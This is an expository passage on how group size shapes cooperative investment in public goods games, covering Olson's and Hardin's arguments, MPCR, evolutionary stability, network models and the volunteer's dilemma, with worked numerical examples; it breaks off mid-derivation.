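# Group size and the evolution of cooperative investment in public goods games

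## The public goods game and what it means to change group size

A public goods game models a situation in which the members of a group contribute individually to something that all of them enjoy. Each member decides how much of a resource, such as money or working time, to put into a common pool. The good this pool provides is worth more to the group than the contributions, and every member receives an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. Economists run the game with volunteers for real money. Evolutionary biologists use it to study how helping at a loss to the helper can persist among animals and people. Since the 1960s researchers in both fields have disagreed about whether large groups invest less than small ones, partly because "a larger group" can mean several different things.

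In the standard, linear version, *n* players each choose an investment *x*. A multiplication factor *r* enlarges the pool before the players divide it equally. Player *i* then earns

payoff of player *i* = (*r*/*n*) × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) − *x*ᵢ

In experiments, players usually start with an endowment, which is added to their payoff. The endowment is the same whatever a player does, so it doesn't affect how the choices compare.

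Suppose four players start with 10 units each, and whatever they invest in a common pool is doubled and shared equally (*n* = 4, *r* = 2). Each unit invested returns half a unit to every player, so the investor loses 0.5 while the other three gain 0.5 each. If everyone invests everything, the pool of 40 becomes 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody invests, each keeps the original 10. But if three invest everything and the fourth invests nothing, the three end with 15 each and the fourth with 25. Benefiting from the pool while contributing little or nothing to it is called free riding.

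The half unit that comes back to the investor is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, define it as the ratio of benefit to cost for a person who moves one token from a private account to the group account. In the linear game it equals *r*/*n*. When the MPCR is below 1, a player who cares only about money does best by investing nothing, whatever the others do. When it is above 1/*n*, each unit invested makes the group as a whole richer. The game is a social dilemma when the MPCR is between these limits, or equivalently when *r* is between 1 and *n*.

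### Overusing a commons and underfunding a shared good

This literature draws on two arguments from the 1960s that writers often conflate. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described herdsmen who graze cattle on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The extra animal also wears down the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

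Hardin's herdsmen overuse a resource that already exists, whereas the players in a public goods game invest too little in one they have yet to create. In both cases, a person weighs a wholly private gain or cost against an effect that everyone shares. Hardin thought of pollution as his pasture in reverse. A person who discharges waste bears less of the damage than it would cost to clean the waste first. But the goods differ in a way that matters for group size. Grass that one cow eats is gone for the other cows, while a lighthouse serves the tenth ship as well as it served the first nine. Evolutionary theorists still use Hardin's phrase, and in the public goods game "tragedy of the commons" means that investment evolves to zero even though everyone would gain if everyone invested.

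The economist Mancur Olson (1965) made group size central to his account of under-provision in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that a member will provide a shared good alone if their share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose a good costs 20 and brings a benefit of 100, which the group divides equally. Each member of a group of four gets 25 and would gain even by paying the whole cost, but each member of a group of ten gets only 10 and would not. Olson concluded that the larger the group, the further it will fall short of the best amount of the good, and the less likely it is to obtain any at all.

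The second half of that conclusion depends on the fixed total of 100. If the good is like the lighthouse and brings 25 to each member however many there are, each person in a group of ten still gains by paying the 20 alone. The shortfall still widens, because the best amount to build rises with the number who benefit, while the amount any one person would pay for stays the same. Olson distinguished "exclusive" goods, whose benefit is fixed in amount, such as a high market price that rival firms share, from "inclusive" goods, whose supply expands with the group, such as a tax cut won by lobbying. He also had reasons for pessimism that do not depend on a shrinking share. In a large group nobody notices whether one member pays, and the cost of organising rises with the number of people.

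Olson exempted small groups from his claim, and he expected a group to do better if one member had an unusually large stake in the good, although that member would then bear a disproportionate share of the cost. He also allowed that coercion or private rewards could get people to contribute. Scholars soon called the argument the "zero contribution thesis", as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls, which leaves out these qualifications. The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. Her point is strongest for goods like lighthouses, where each new member is one more person who might value the good enough to pay for it.

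### Three ways to enlarge a group

The same ambiguity appears in the linear game. Because the MPCR is *r*/*n*, changing *n* must also change *r*, the MPCR, or both. The table enlarges the four-player group from the example to forty players, once with the same *r* and once with the same MPCR. Each player still has 10 units.

| | *n* | *r* | MPCR | Each earns if all invest | Each earns if none invests | Private loss from investing all 10 |
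|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Larger group, same *r* | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Larger group, same MPCR | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 5 |

With *r* held at 2, individuals get back less of what they invest as the group grows, but the payoff from full cooperation stays at 20. This naturally describes a good that suffers from crowding, since a given pool is shared among more people. Thomas, Næss and colleagues (2016), in *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment*, used this version with reindeer herders in Norway. They multiplied every group's pool by 1.5, so the MPCR, counted over all the herders in a group, fell from 0.107 in a group of 14 to 0.020 in a group of 76.

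With the MPCR held at 0.5, the private cost of investing stays the same, while the payoff from full cooperation rises from 20 to 200. Each unit a player invests now gives 39 other people half a unit each. Isaac and colleagues call the effect of group size under these conditions a "pure numbers" effect, as distinct from the effect of a falling MPCR. Two of them, Isaac and Walker, had already drawn this distinction in the laboratory in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), which found that larger groups were less efficient when growth also lowered the marginal return.

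The benefit function can also be curved, so that as the group grows, the value of one more contribution depends on how many others there are. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, give the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood after an attack. Each litre up to the fiftieth may save a life, and the fifty-first adds nothing. A larger group of donors increases the benefit only up to that point, so neither row of the table describes the whole range. The effect of group size then depends on the shape of the curve. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, argue that the benefit of most real public goods rises quickly at first and then levels off.

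Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from mixing these cases. A researcher who keeps *r* constant and finds less investment in large groups has not contradicted one who keeps the MPCR constant and finds more. Pereda and colleagues explain the older dispute in the same way. In their account, scholars who expected cooperation to decline with group size assumed that its benefits shrink as groups grow, while those who expected the opposite assumed that they need not. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) looked at earlier one-shot studies of the *N*-person prisoner's dilemma, a related game in which a cooperator pays a cost to produce a benefit that the other players share. Those experiments had changed the cost or the benefit along with the group size, so their results could not show which change had affected cooperation. Separating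 these effects will not resolve every conflict in the evidence, since studies also differ in their participants and in whether people play once or many times.

### Why the linear game has a switch and no slope

In the linear game, an extra unit of investment changes the investor's payoff by *r*/*n* − 1, however much anyone has already invested. A self-interested player should therefore invest everything if *n* < *r* and nothing if *n* > *r*, and is indifferent if *n* = *r*. If *r* is fixed, the best investment drops from everything to nothing as *n* passes *r*, instead of declining gradually with group size as intuition usually suggests. With *r* = 2, each unit invested loses a third of a unit in a group of three and 0.95 of a unit in a group of forty, but the best investment is zero in both. If the MPCR stays at 0.5, a self-interested player invests nothing in a group of any size.

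A gradual decline therefore requires a further assumption. One possibility is a curved benefit function, under which the return on the next unit falls as the pool fills, so a player may want to invest only part of what they have. Another is a motive besides private gain. Barcelo and Capraro consider players who care partly about the total welfare of the group. Suppose a player gives a weight *α*, between 0 and 1, to the group's total payoff and the remaining weight, 1 − *α*, to their own. This player invests when *α* is larger than (*n* − *r*)/(*r*(*n* − 1)). In the original four-player group the threshold is 0.33. In the group of forty with the same *r* it rises to 0.49, so only more public-spirited people invest. In the group of forty with the same MPCR it drops to about 0.03, so almost anyone with a trace of concern for the group invests. If people differ in *α*, average investment changes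 smoothly with group size, and the same motive makes it fall when *r* is held fixed and rise when the MPCR is held fixed.

### Selection in place of reasoning

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption, made so far, that players work out their best move. Each individual has a strategy, such as "invest" or "do not invest", but need not understand it. Individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit the strategy, or attract more imitators, who copy it. Either way, strategies that earn more than the average become more common, and a population can reach the same outcome as players who work out their best move.

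The simplest setting is a well-mixed population, a large population in which groups form at random. The replicator dynamic is the equation for how a strategy spreads in it. If a fraction *p* of the population invests, then

rate of change of *p* = *p* × (average payoff of investors − average payoff of the whole population)

In the linear game, investors and free riders meet the same mix of partners on average, so their payoffs differ only by the investor's own unit, which costs 1 and returns *r*/*n*. Free riders therefore earn more whenever *n* is larger than *r*, whether investors are common or rare, and the share of investors, *p*, falls towards zero. This is the same threshold as for the self-interested player. Above it, group size changes how fast *p* falls but not where it ends up. With *r* = 2 and 90 per cent investors at the start, *p* falls to half after about 4.4 units of time in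 groups of four and about 2.3 units in groups of forty.

This result depends on the assumption of random mixing. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2011) simulates individuals who interact only with their neighbours. In these simulations, larger groups could sharply reduce the value of *r* that cooperators needed to survive, and the threshold did not approach the well-mixed value even when groups were very large.

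A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. In the four-player example, universal investment is not stable. Everyone earns 20, but a rare free rider among three investors earns 25, so free riding spreads. Universal free riding is stable because everyone earns 10, while a rare individual who invests all 10 units gets only 5 back. The stable population earns half as much as one in which everyone invests, so evolutionary stability does not guarantee a good outcome for the group.

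Real investment often varies by degree, and theorists model this with adaptive dynamics. They start with a population in which everyone invests the same amount *x* and introduce a rare mutant that invests slightly more or less. If the mutant earns more than the residents, it replaces them and its investment becomes the new *x*. As further small mutations arise, the population moves in whichever direction selection favours. In the linear game with *n* above *r*, a mutant that invests less always earns more, so *x* gradually falls to zero. With curved benefits, the advantage of investing less can shrink as *x* falls and vanish at some intermediate level.

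An intermediate investment level of this kind is convergence stable if small evolutionary steps lead towards it from both sides. Even after a population reaches such a level, mutants that invest slightly more and mutants that invest slightly less can sometimes both earn more than the residents. The population then splits into coexisting high investors and near free riders. Theorists call this process evolutionary branching and its outcome the tragedy of the commune.

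## Continuous investment in groups of fixed size

When benefits level off, selection brings investment to an intermediate level, and a little algebra shows how this level depends on group size. Suppose that the good is like the lighthouse, so that every member of a group receives the same benefit *f*, which depends only on the group's total investment. One individual invests *x*, while each of the other *n* − 1 members invests *X*. The individual then earns

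*f*(*x* + (*n* − 1)*X*) − *x*

One more unit of investment costs 1 and raises the benefit by the slope of *f* at the group's current total. If that slope is above 1, a mutant that invests slightly more than the residents earns more than they do and spreads. If it is below 1, a mutant that invests slightly less spreads. A benefit function that rises steeply and then levels off has a slope of exactly 1 at a single total, *T*. Investment rises while groups have less than *T* in the pool and falls while they have more, so the population settles where *n* equal investments add up to *T*:

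stable investment per individual = *T*/*n*

The condition that determines *T* does not contain *n*, so groups of every size end up with the same pool, and each member's investment is inversely proportional to group size.

The group as a whole would do better with more investment. Each unit benefits all *n* members, so their combined payoff keeps rising until *n* times the slope of the benefit curve equals 1. In a larger group, this happens on a flatter part of the curve, so the total investment that maximizes the combined payoff is larger.

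Suppose each member receives a benefit equal to four times the square root of the group's total investment, and each unit invested costs the investor 1. The slope of the benefit is 2 divided by the square root of the total, which equals 1 when the total is 4. Each member therefore invests 2 in a pair, 1 in a group of four and 0.5 in a group of eight. The best total for the group is 4*n*², or 16, 64 and 256 for these sizes. Members of the larger groups are still better off than members of a pair, because they receive the same benefit of 8 and invest less. Each member's payoff is 6, 7 and 7.5 in the three groups, compared with 8, 16 and 32 at the best total, so members of a pair get three quarters of what they could and members of a group of eight get less than a quarter.

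The stable level also resists larger mutations. In the group of four, everyone invests 1 and earns 7. A mutant that invests nothing earns 4√3, or about 6.93, and one that invests 2 earns about 6.94. Neither mutant can spread, so evolutionary branching cannot begin here, although it can when groups differ in size.

The mutant that invests nothing earns more than the three others in its group, who earn 5.93 each. It fails because it competes with the whole population, and nearly everyone else is in a group without a free rider and earns 7. This protection is weaker in a small population. In *Mixed strategy under generalized public goods games*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2015) analysed groups of *n* that form at random from a population of *N*. In their model, the evolving trait is the probability of investing everything. They found that selection acts as if the return on an extra investment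 were multiplied by (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1). If the group is the whole population, this factor is zero and investment disappears whatever the benefit function.

The same factor applies when the trait is an amount, because it reflects how often residents share a group with the mutant and benefit from its investment. In a population of 20, the stable total in the square-root example is 3.6 for pairs, 2.8 for groups of four and 1.6 for groups of eight. The rule *T*/*n* therefore overestimates investment when a group makes up a large part of the population with which its members compete.

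### Goods that members must divide

Now suppose the group must divide the same benefit equally among its members, as rival firms divide a market. An investor receives only 1/*n* of what each unit adds, so selection stops raising investment where the slope of the original benefit curve is *n*. In the square-root example, the stable total becomes 4/*n*², and each member invests 4/*n*³.

| Good | *n* | Stable total | Each invests | Each earns | Best total for the group | Each could earn |
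|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the full benefit | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 64 | 16 |
| | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 256 | 32 |
| Members divide the benefit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| | 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.44 | 4 | 1 |
| | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0078 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.5 |

When everyone gets the full benefit, a larger group lowers individual investment only because each member relies on the others to help fill the pool. When members divide the benefit, a larger group also lowers the return on each unit invested, so the pool shrinks and more people contribute to it. In this example, both goods fall short of the group's best payoff by the same proportion, but that best payoff rises with group size when everyone gets the full benefit and falls when members divide it.

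Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, illustrate the two cases with purchases for a university department. Suppose that half the members want to use a computer terminal at any time and that everyone may use every terminal. A department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A professor who buys one terminal for $500 raises her access by 10 percentage points in the small department and by 1 point in the large one. To break even, she would have to value full access at $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one. A software licence for the shared computer is a good of the lighthouse kind, and a professor who needs it buys it whether 10 or 100 others also use it.

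The constant total in the upper half of the table is a special case even for goods that everyone enjoys in full. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, studied how far a person cuts back when others provide one more unit. With the payoff used above, the cut is exactly one unit, because the investor wants a pool of *T* no matter who provides it. Chamberlin pointed out that Olson's book considered only this case. A person with a limited budget may cut back by less, because what others provide is like extra income, and the person spends some of that income on the good. Chamberlin showed that this income effect makes total provision of an inclusive good rise with group size, while a congestion effect makes total provision of an exclusive good fall. Oliver and Marwell's example of a power cut fits the pattern for inclusive goods. When more households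 lose power, the company usually receives more calls, although a smaller proportion of the households may ring.

Rising marginal costs can also change the total invested. In the examples so far, the tenth unit of investment costs as much as the first. This is plausible for money that a person can borrow freely, but not for time, since each further hour given up leaves fewer for everything else. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modeled a contest with rising marginal costs between groups, such as rival lobbies. A group's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort that the groups make. Part of the prize may benefit every member in full, while the rest is divided among them. They found that members of larger groups always contribute less. However, if the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort or faster, the total contributed does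 not fall with group size, even if the group must divide the whole prize.

The square-root example behaves in the same way when an investment of *x* costs *x*²/2 instead of *x*, so that the marginal cost is *x*. If everyone gets the full benefit, members of groups of two, four and eight invest 1.26, 1 and 0.79, and the total rises from 2.5 to 4 and then 6.3. If members divide the benefit, the total is 1.59 at every size, because spreading the investment over more people lowers each member's marginal cost enough to offset the smaller return. If costs rise more steeply than this, the total increases with group size even when members divide the benefit.

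When costs rise more slowly, the outcome depends on how much of the prize is shared, meaning that every member enjoys it in full. For example, if a 1 per cent increase in effort raises marginal cost by half a per cent, a larger group is more likely to win when the shared part makes up at least half of the prize's value to each member. Each member's portion of the divided part shrinks as the group grows, so any prize with some shared part eventually meets this condition. Esteban and Ray suggest that this explains why lobbies for poorer people, who give time more often than money, tend to be broad, while lobbies for tax cuts or tariffs tend to be narrow.

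Even when a larger group is more likely to win, its members can be worse off. Esteban and Ray proved that payoffs per head fall with group size when the group divides the prize completely and rise when every member enjoys all of it. Their result on total effort also assumes that the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. If even the smallest contribution has a real cost per unit, contributing to a divided good is no longer worthwhile for individuals in a large enough group, because each member's return falls below that cost.

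All these calculations treat individuals as identical. Oliver and Marwell showed that differences between people can help large groups when the cost of the good does not depend on the number of users. Suppose one computer user in 100 is willing and able to pay the whole fee for connecting a site to an international network. The chance that a site has at least one such person is about 10 per cent with 10 users, about 60 per cent with 100, and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000.

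Larger groups may also need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell consider a software package that costs $125 and a population whose members would pay $5 on average. If everyone would pay exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy the package. If the amounts vary with a standard deviation of $1, it takes the 20 most generous people in a group of 100, 17 in a group of 1,000 and 16 in a group of 10,000. Most evolutionary models leave out such variation because they start with everyone investing the same amount.

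### Benefits that start slowly

Some goods yield little until investment reaches a certain scale. For example, a pack of hunters may need several members before it can bring down large prey. The benefit function is then S-shaped. It starts almost flat, steepens, and levels off. Its slope rises above 1 at a total investment of *L* and falls back below 1 at a higher total, *T*. An extra unit of investment adds more than one unit of benefit only between these two totals.

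Molina and Earn (2016), in *Evolutionary stability in continuous nonlinear public goods games*, worked out the stable investment levels for every continuous benefit function of this type. The square-root function belongs to the same class, with *L* equal to zero. They assume a very large, well-mixed population and count benefits from the level that a group receives when nobody invests. Their theorem has three cases:

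- If *f*(*T*) is at least *T*, an individual would lose nothing by paying for the whole pool alone. The only evolutionarily stable investment is *T*/*n*.
- If *f*(*T*) is less than *T*, zero investment is stable. An investment of *T*/*n* is also stable if a member who withdrew its share would lose more in benefit than it saved, that is, if *f*(*T*) − *f*((*n* − 1)*T*/*n*) is greater than *T*/*n*.
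- If *f*(*T*) is less than *T* and a member could withdraw its share without loss, zero is the only stable investment.

Every stable level in the theorem is also convergence stable. The square-root example falls under the first case because an individual who invested all 4 units alone would receive 8.

A bridge illustrates the other two cases if it costs 100 in total, is worth 30 to each user and is nearly worthless until it is almost finished. Nobody would build it alone, so zero investment is stable at every group size. In a group of three, each share is 33.3, so a member who withdraws saves more than the 30 they lose, and zero is the only stable outcome. In a group of four, each share is 25, so a member who withdraws loses more than they save, and the group can sustain the bridge.

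Molina and Earn concluded from their condition that larger groups are more likely to have a stable investment level above zero, as long as each member's benefit from a given pool does not shrink as the group grows. As *n* increases, the shares of the other *n* − 1 members add up to nearly *T*. Once their total exceeds *L*, every unit the last member adds, up to *T*, returns at least as much to that member as they give up, so the condition holds automatically.

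Group size also affects whether a population can reach that level. With an S-shaped benefit, populations that start below a threshold of *L*/*n* per individual evolve to zero investment, and those that start above it evolve to *T*/*n*. In the curve that Molina and Earn use as an illustration, *L* is about 36.2 and *T* about 56.9. The threshold is therefore about 6 per individual in groups of six and about 3 in groups of twelve, and the higher stable level is about 9.5 in groups of six and about 4.7 in groups of twelve. A population that starts at 4 per individual will lose all investment in groups of six but reach the higher stable level in groups of twelve.

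Dividing the benefit removes this advantage. The illustrated curve has a maximum slope of 2.5, so if three or more members divide the benefit, each unit invested returns less to the investor than it costs, and zero is the only stable investment. For an S-shaped good, adding members can therefore create or destroy a cooperative outcome, depending on whether newcomers use up part of the benefit.

The theorem's condition on withdrawal rules out invasion by mutants that differ greatly from the residents, such as complete free riders. Adaptive dynamics considers only small changes, and by that weaker test *T*/*n* is always stable once a population has reached it. Molina and Earn note that the stricter test suits individuals who can change their behaviour freely, because they can switch from a full share to nothing in one step. They also proved that *T*/*n* resists nearby strategies whatever fraction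 of the population uses them, as might happen when a group of migrants arrives. These results assume that every unit of investment costs the same. Molina and Earn measure investment by its cost to the investor, so if two half-sized contributions cost less than one whole one, as in Esteban and Ray's model, the total would no longer determine the benefit.

### Investing among neighbours

Animals and people mostly interact with those around them, and their offspring or imitators tend to live nearby. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, placed individuals on a network in which each has *n* − 1 neighbours. Each individual plays *n* games, one in the group centred on itself and one in the group centred on each neighbour. A randomly chosen individual then dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with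 higher earners more likely to succeed.

Because offspring settle next to their parents, individuals who invest alike end up together. In the approximation that Luo and colleagues use, a rare mutant type makes up 1/(*n* − 2) of a mutant's neighbours. That is one third in groups of five, whereas in a large well-mixed population a rare mutant almost never meets another. Part of what a generous mutant invests therefore goes to other generous mutants. Investment stops changing when

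(*n* + 2) × slope of the benefit = *n* × marginal cost

In a well-mixed population the slope has to equal the marginal cost, but on the network it only has to reach *n*/(*n* + 2) of that cost, so individuals invest more. In the square-root example, the stable total on the network is 7.84 in groups of five, 6.25 in groups of eight and 4.16 in groups of a hundred, compared with 4 at every size under random mixing. The network raises investment most in small groups, and both the total and each member's share fall as groups on the network grow.

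Investment in the linear game does not settle at an intermediate level on the network either. Luo and colleagues, who write the multiplication factor *r* as a benefit-to-cost ratio, *b*/*c*, found that investment evolves to its maximum if this ratio exceeds *n*²/(*n* + 2) and to zero if it is lower. In groups of five the threshold is 3.57, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population. In groups of twenty it is 18.2 instead of 20. The reduction is always less than 2, so it matters less as groups grow. This is because individuals in larger groups on this network also have more neighbours, so a smaller proportion of each mutant's neighbours are mutants too.

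Luo and colleagues found that when benefits level off, there is a single stable investment, which falls with group size. In one of their examples, individuals can invest up to 1 unit at a cost of 1 per unit, and the benefit approaches a ceiling of 10 as the pool grows. The stable investment is 0.53 in groups of five, and their formula gives 0.32 in groups of eight. Under random mixing, it would be 0.46 in groups of five. Simulations with 10,000 individuals on a square grid settled close to the predicted value.

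Luo and colleagues also studied a steep S-shaped benefit, where most of the benefit arrives around a threshold. The table shows the four cases they simulated, all with groups of five and a maximum investment of 1 per member.

| Threshold for the group's total | *b*/*c* | Hurdle per individual | Stable level above the hurdle | Simulated populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | none | 0.43 | from 0.1, rose to about 0.43 |
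| 2 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.57 | from 0.2, fell to 0; from 0.3, rose to about 0.57 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | from 0.3, fell to 0; from 0.5, rose to about 0.80 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.75 | 1 (the maximum) | from 0.6, fell to 0; from 0.8, rose to 1 |

A low threshold lets investment grow from almost nothing. A higher one creates a hurdle like the one in Molina and Earn's model, and when the threshold equals the most that the group can invest, a population ends up investing either everything or nothing. The benefit-to-cost ratio differs between the rows, so they do not isolate the effect of the threshold. The rows all use the same group size, but the formula behind them also applies to other sizes. With a threshold of 2 and a ratio of 10, increasing group size from five to eight lowers the hurdle from 0.23 to 0.15 and the stable level of investment from 0.57 to 0.35.

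In the earlier simulations of *Impact of generalized benefit functions on the evolution of cooperation* (Chen, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2012), individuals on a square grid copied the investments of neighbours who earned more, again in groups of five. Investment was highest at an intermediate threshold. When the threshold was low, groups received most of the benefit anyway and those who held back did better. When it was high, even generous individuals saw little return.

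Investment also depended on the steepness of the curve. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues set the cost of a unit at a tenth of the maximum benefit. By their formula, the group gains from some investment when the steepness exceeds 0.08, but a single investor in a well-mixed population gains only when it exceeds 0.4. Investment on the grid died out at a steepness of 0.1, which lies between these values. At a steepness of 10 and a threshold of 2.5, individuals who invested 0.55 displaced both those who invested 0.1 and those who invested 1. This result is close to the *T*/*n* rule, since five shares of 0.55 just pass the threshold.

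### Very large groups on a grid

Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, ran the simulations mentioned earlier, in which large groups helped cooperators. Players on a square grid invest either one unit or nothing, in groups of 5 to 445 members. Each player belongs to as many overlapping groups as a group has members and adds up its payoffs from all of them. It may then copy another player who has earned more.

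The MPCR that cooperators needed to survive fell as groups grew. Cooperators still died out at an MPCR of 0.74 in groups of five and at 0.24 in groups of 301. Szolnoki and Perc chose these values to be about equally far below the point at which cooperators begin to survive for each group size. The multiplication factor still has to be much higher in the large groups, since an MPCR of 0.24 among 301 players means that *r* is about 72.

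The advantage arises because the players who share pools with an individual differ from those it might copy. A compact cluster of cooperators fills the many pools its members belong to. Free riders deep inside their own territory belong to nearly empty pools, so they earn little and the cluster can expand at their expense. In a large group, cooperators collect much of their income from distant players they do not compete with directly. The effect was strongest when players copied only their four nearest neighbours, weaker when they could copy anyone in the group centred on themselves, and weakest when they could copy anyone from any of their groups. An intermediate group size was best in a variant where players could copy anyone from any of their groups but earned payoffs only from the group centred on themselves.

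Large groups also allow free riders to recover after becoming rare. In groups of 445 with an MPCR of 0.6, the share of cooperators rose well above its starting level and then collapsed to zero. As free riders became rare, the few that remained belonged to hundreds of groups full of cooperators and earned so much that others began to copy them. In groups of five with an MPCR of 0.7, the share of cooperators declined from the start. In their later review, *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) identify this recovery of free riders as what limits the benefit of large groups.

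Luo and colleagues' threshold of *n*²/(*n* + 2) corresponds to an MPCR of *n*/(*n* + 2), which instead rises with group size, from 0.71 in groups of five to 0.99 in groups of 301. The two models roughly agree for small groups but differ widely for large ones.

Part of the gap arises because the thresholds measure different things. Szolnoki and Perc recorded the point at which some cooperators survive alongside free riders, and eliminating the free riders requires a higher multiplication factor. Luo and colleagues calculated the point at which selection favours ever larger investments until everyone invests the maximum. The starting conditions also differ. Szolnoki and Perc's main simulations begin with equal numbers of cooperators and free riders, who can form large patches, whereas Luo and colleagues follow a rare mutant that invests slightly more or less than everyone around it.

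The two models differ in who competes with whom, and this difference matters most for the effect of group size. On Luo and colleagues' network, a bigger group always means more neighbours competing for each vacant place, which dilutes the clusters on which investment depends. On Szolnoki and Perc's grid, groups can grow from 5 to 445 members while each player still copies the same four neighbours, so large groups give cooperators a wider source of income without exposing them to more rivals.

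Both models predict less cooperation in larger groups if *r* stays the same. With *r* at 4, investment in Luo and colleagues' linear game goes to the maximum in groups of five and to zero in groups of six, and cooperators on the grid could not survive in groups of 301. The models disagree when the MPCR stays the same. At an MPCR of 0.5, investment on the network goes to zero in groups of both five and 301, while cooperators on the grid die out in groups of five but can persist in groups of 301, at least when copying is local.

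Perc and colleagues caution that most work on structured populations explores theoretical possibilities and has little direct connection to particular experiments. They argue that a model of a yeast colony in which some cells make an enzyme that feeds the others should base who competes with whom on how the cells are arranged and how fast the relevant biochemical processes run.

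## Cooperate-or-defect models in groups of fixed size

Many models of public goods offer individuals only two options, as when a witness to a fire either calls the fire brigade or does not. Cooperators incur a fixed cost *c*, and defectors incur none. These models therefore track the evolution of the share of cooperators in the population, *p*, rather than the amount each individual invests.

Whether cooperating pays depends on what the rest of the group does. Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, start from an individual with *n* − 1 co-players, of whom *k* cooperate. Its gain from switching, *d*ₖ, is what it would earn by cooperating minus what it would earn by defecting. If every member of a group with *j* cooperators receives a benefit *u*ⱼ, then

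*d*ₖ = *u*ₖ₊₁ − *u*ₖ − *c*

In the linear game with a cost of 1, this is *r*/*n* − 1 for every *k*. With a curved benefit function it can be positive for some values of *k* and negative for others.

Individuals do not know in advance which group they will join. In a large well-mixed population each co-player cooperates with probability *p*, so the chance that exactly *k* of them cooperate follows the binomial distribution. The gain function averages the gains from switching over these chances:

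*g*ₙ(*p*) = sum over *k* of [chance that *k* of *n* − 1 co-players cooperate] × *d*ₖ

Under the replicator dynamic, *p* changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*ₙ(*p*), so cooperators spread wherever the gain function is positive. A share at which the gain function is zero is a rest point. If the function changes from positive to negative there as *p* increases, the rest point is stable, and the population returns to it after a small disturbance. If the function changes from negative to positive, the rest point is unstable, and cooperation declines from below it and grows from above it.

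*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) showed that the number of mixed rest points cannot exceed the number of sign changes in the sequence *d*₀, *d*₁, …. The linear game has no sign change, so one strategy always takes over.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, one cooperator is enough to provide the whole benefit. Suppose that volunteering costs 1 and that every member receives 5 if anyone volunteers. An individual whose co-players all defect gains 4 by volunteering. If at least one co-player volunteers, another volunteer only loses 1. The chance that no co-player volunteers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so

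*g*ₙ(*p*) = 5(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

This is zero when the chance that nobody else volunteers is exactly one fifth, which gives

stable share of volunteers = 1 − (1/5)^(1/(*n* − 1))

| *n* | Stable share | Average volunteers per group | Chance that nobody volunteers | Average payoff | Share with the highest average payoff | That payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.05 |
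| 5 | 0.33 | 1.66 | 0.13 | 4 | 0.55 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.35 | 4.58 |

The average number of volunteers hardly changes with group size, much as the total investment stayed at *T* in the continuous model. But in that model everyone invested the same amount and every group filled its pool. With all-or-nothing choices and random groups, some groups have several volunteers and others have none.

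The chance that a group fails rises towards 0.2 as groups get larger, but never reaches it. At the stable share of cooperators, the chance that everyone else in an individual's group defects is 0.2, whatever the group's size. The group fails only if that individual defects too, and individuals defect more often in larger groups. This holds when all groups are the same size, and the stable share changes when sizes vary.

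At a stable rest point, the average payoff is 4 at every group size, since a volunteer always earns 5 − 1 and defectors earn the same. Members of larger groups could do better, because more people benefit from each volunteer, but selection leaves them no better off than members of a pair.

The outcome is worse if the members must divide the benefit of 5. A lone volunteer then receives only 5/*n*, and the stable share of volunteers is 0.60 in pairs, 0.23 in groups of three and 0.07 in groups of four. Nobody volunteers in groups of five or more, because even a volunteer whose help is certain to matter at best breaks even.

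In a variant by Weesie and Franzen, which Peña and Nöldeke also analyse, the volunteers split the cost. Cooperation is then higher but still declines with group size. If everyone again receives the full benefit of 5, the stable shares of cooperators are 0.89, 0.46 and 0.25 in groups of two, five and ten.

### The effect of one more member

Peña and Nöldeke's main result covers every game of this kind in which payoffs depend on the number of cooperators but not directly on group size. A good of the lighthouse kind meets this condition. Suppose that one person joins a group. With probability 1 − *p* the newcomer defects, and an individual's gain from switching stays the same. With probability *p* the newcomer cooperates, and the gain moves one step along the sequence, from *d*ₖ to *d*ₖ₊₁. The gain functions for neighbouring group sizes therefore obey a simple identity:

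*g*ₙ(*p*) = *g*ₙ₊₁(*p*) − (*p*/*n*) × slope of *g*ₙ₊₁ at *p*

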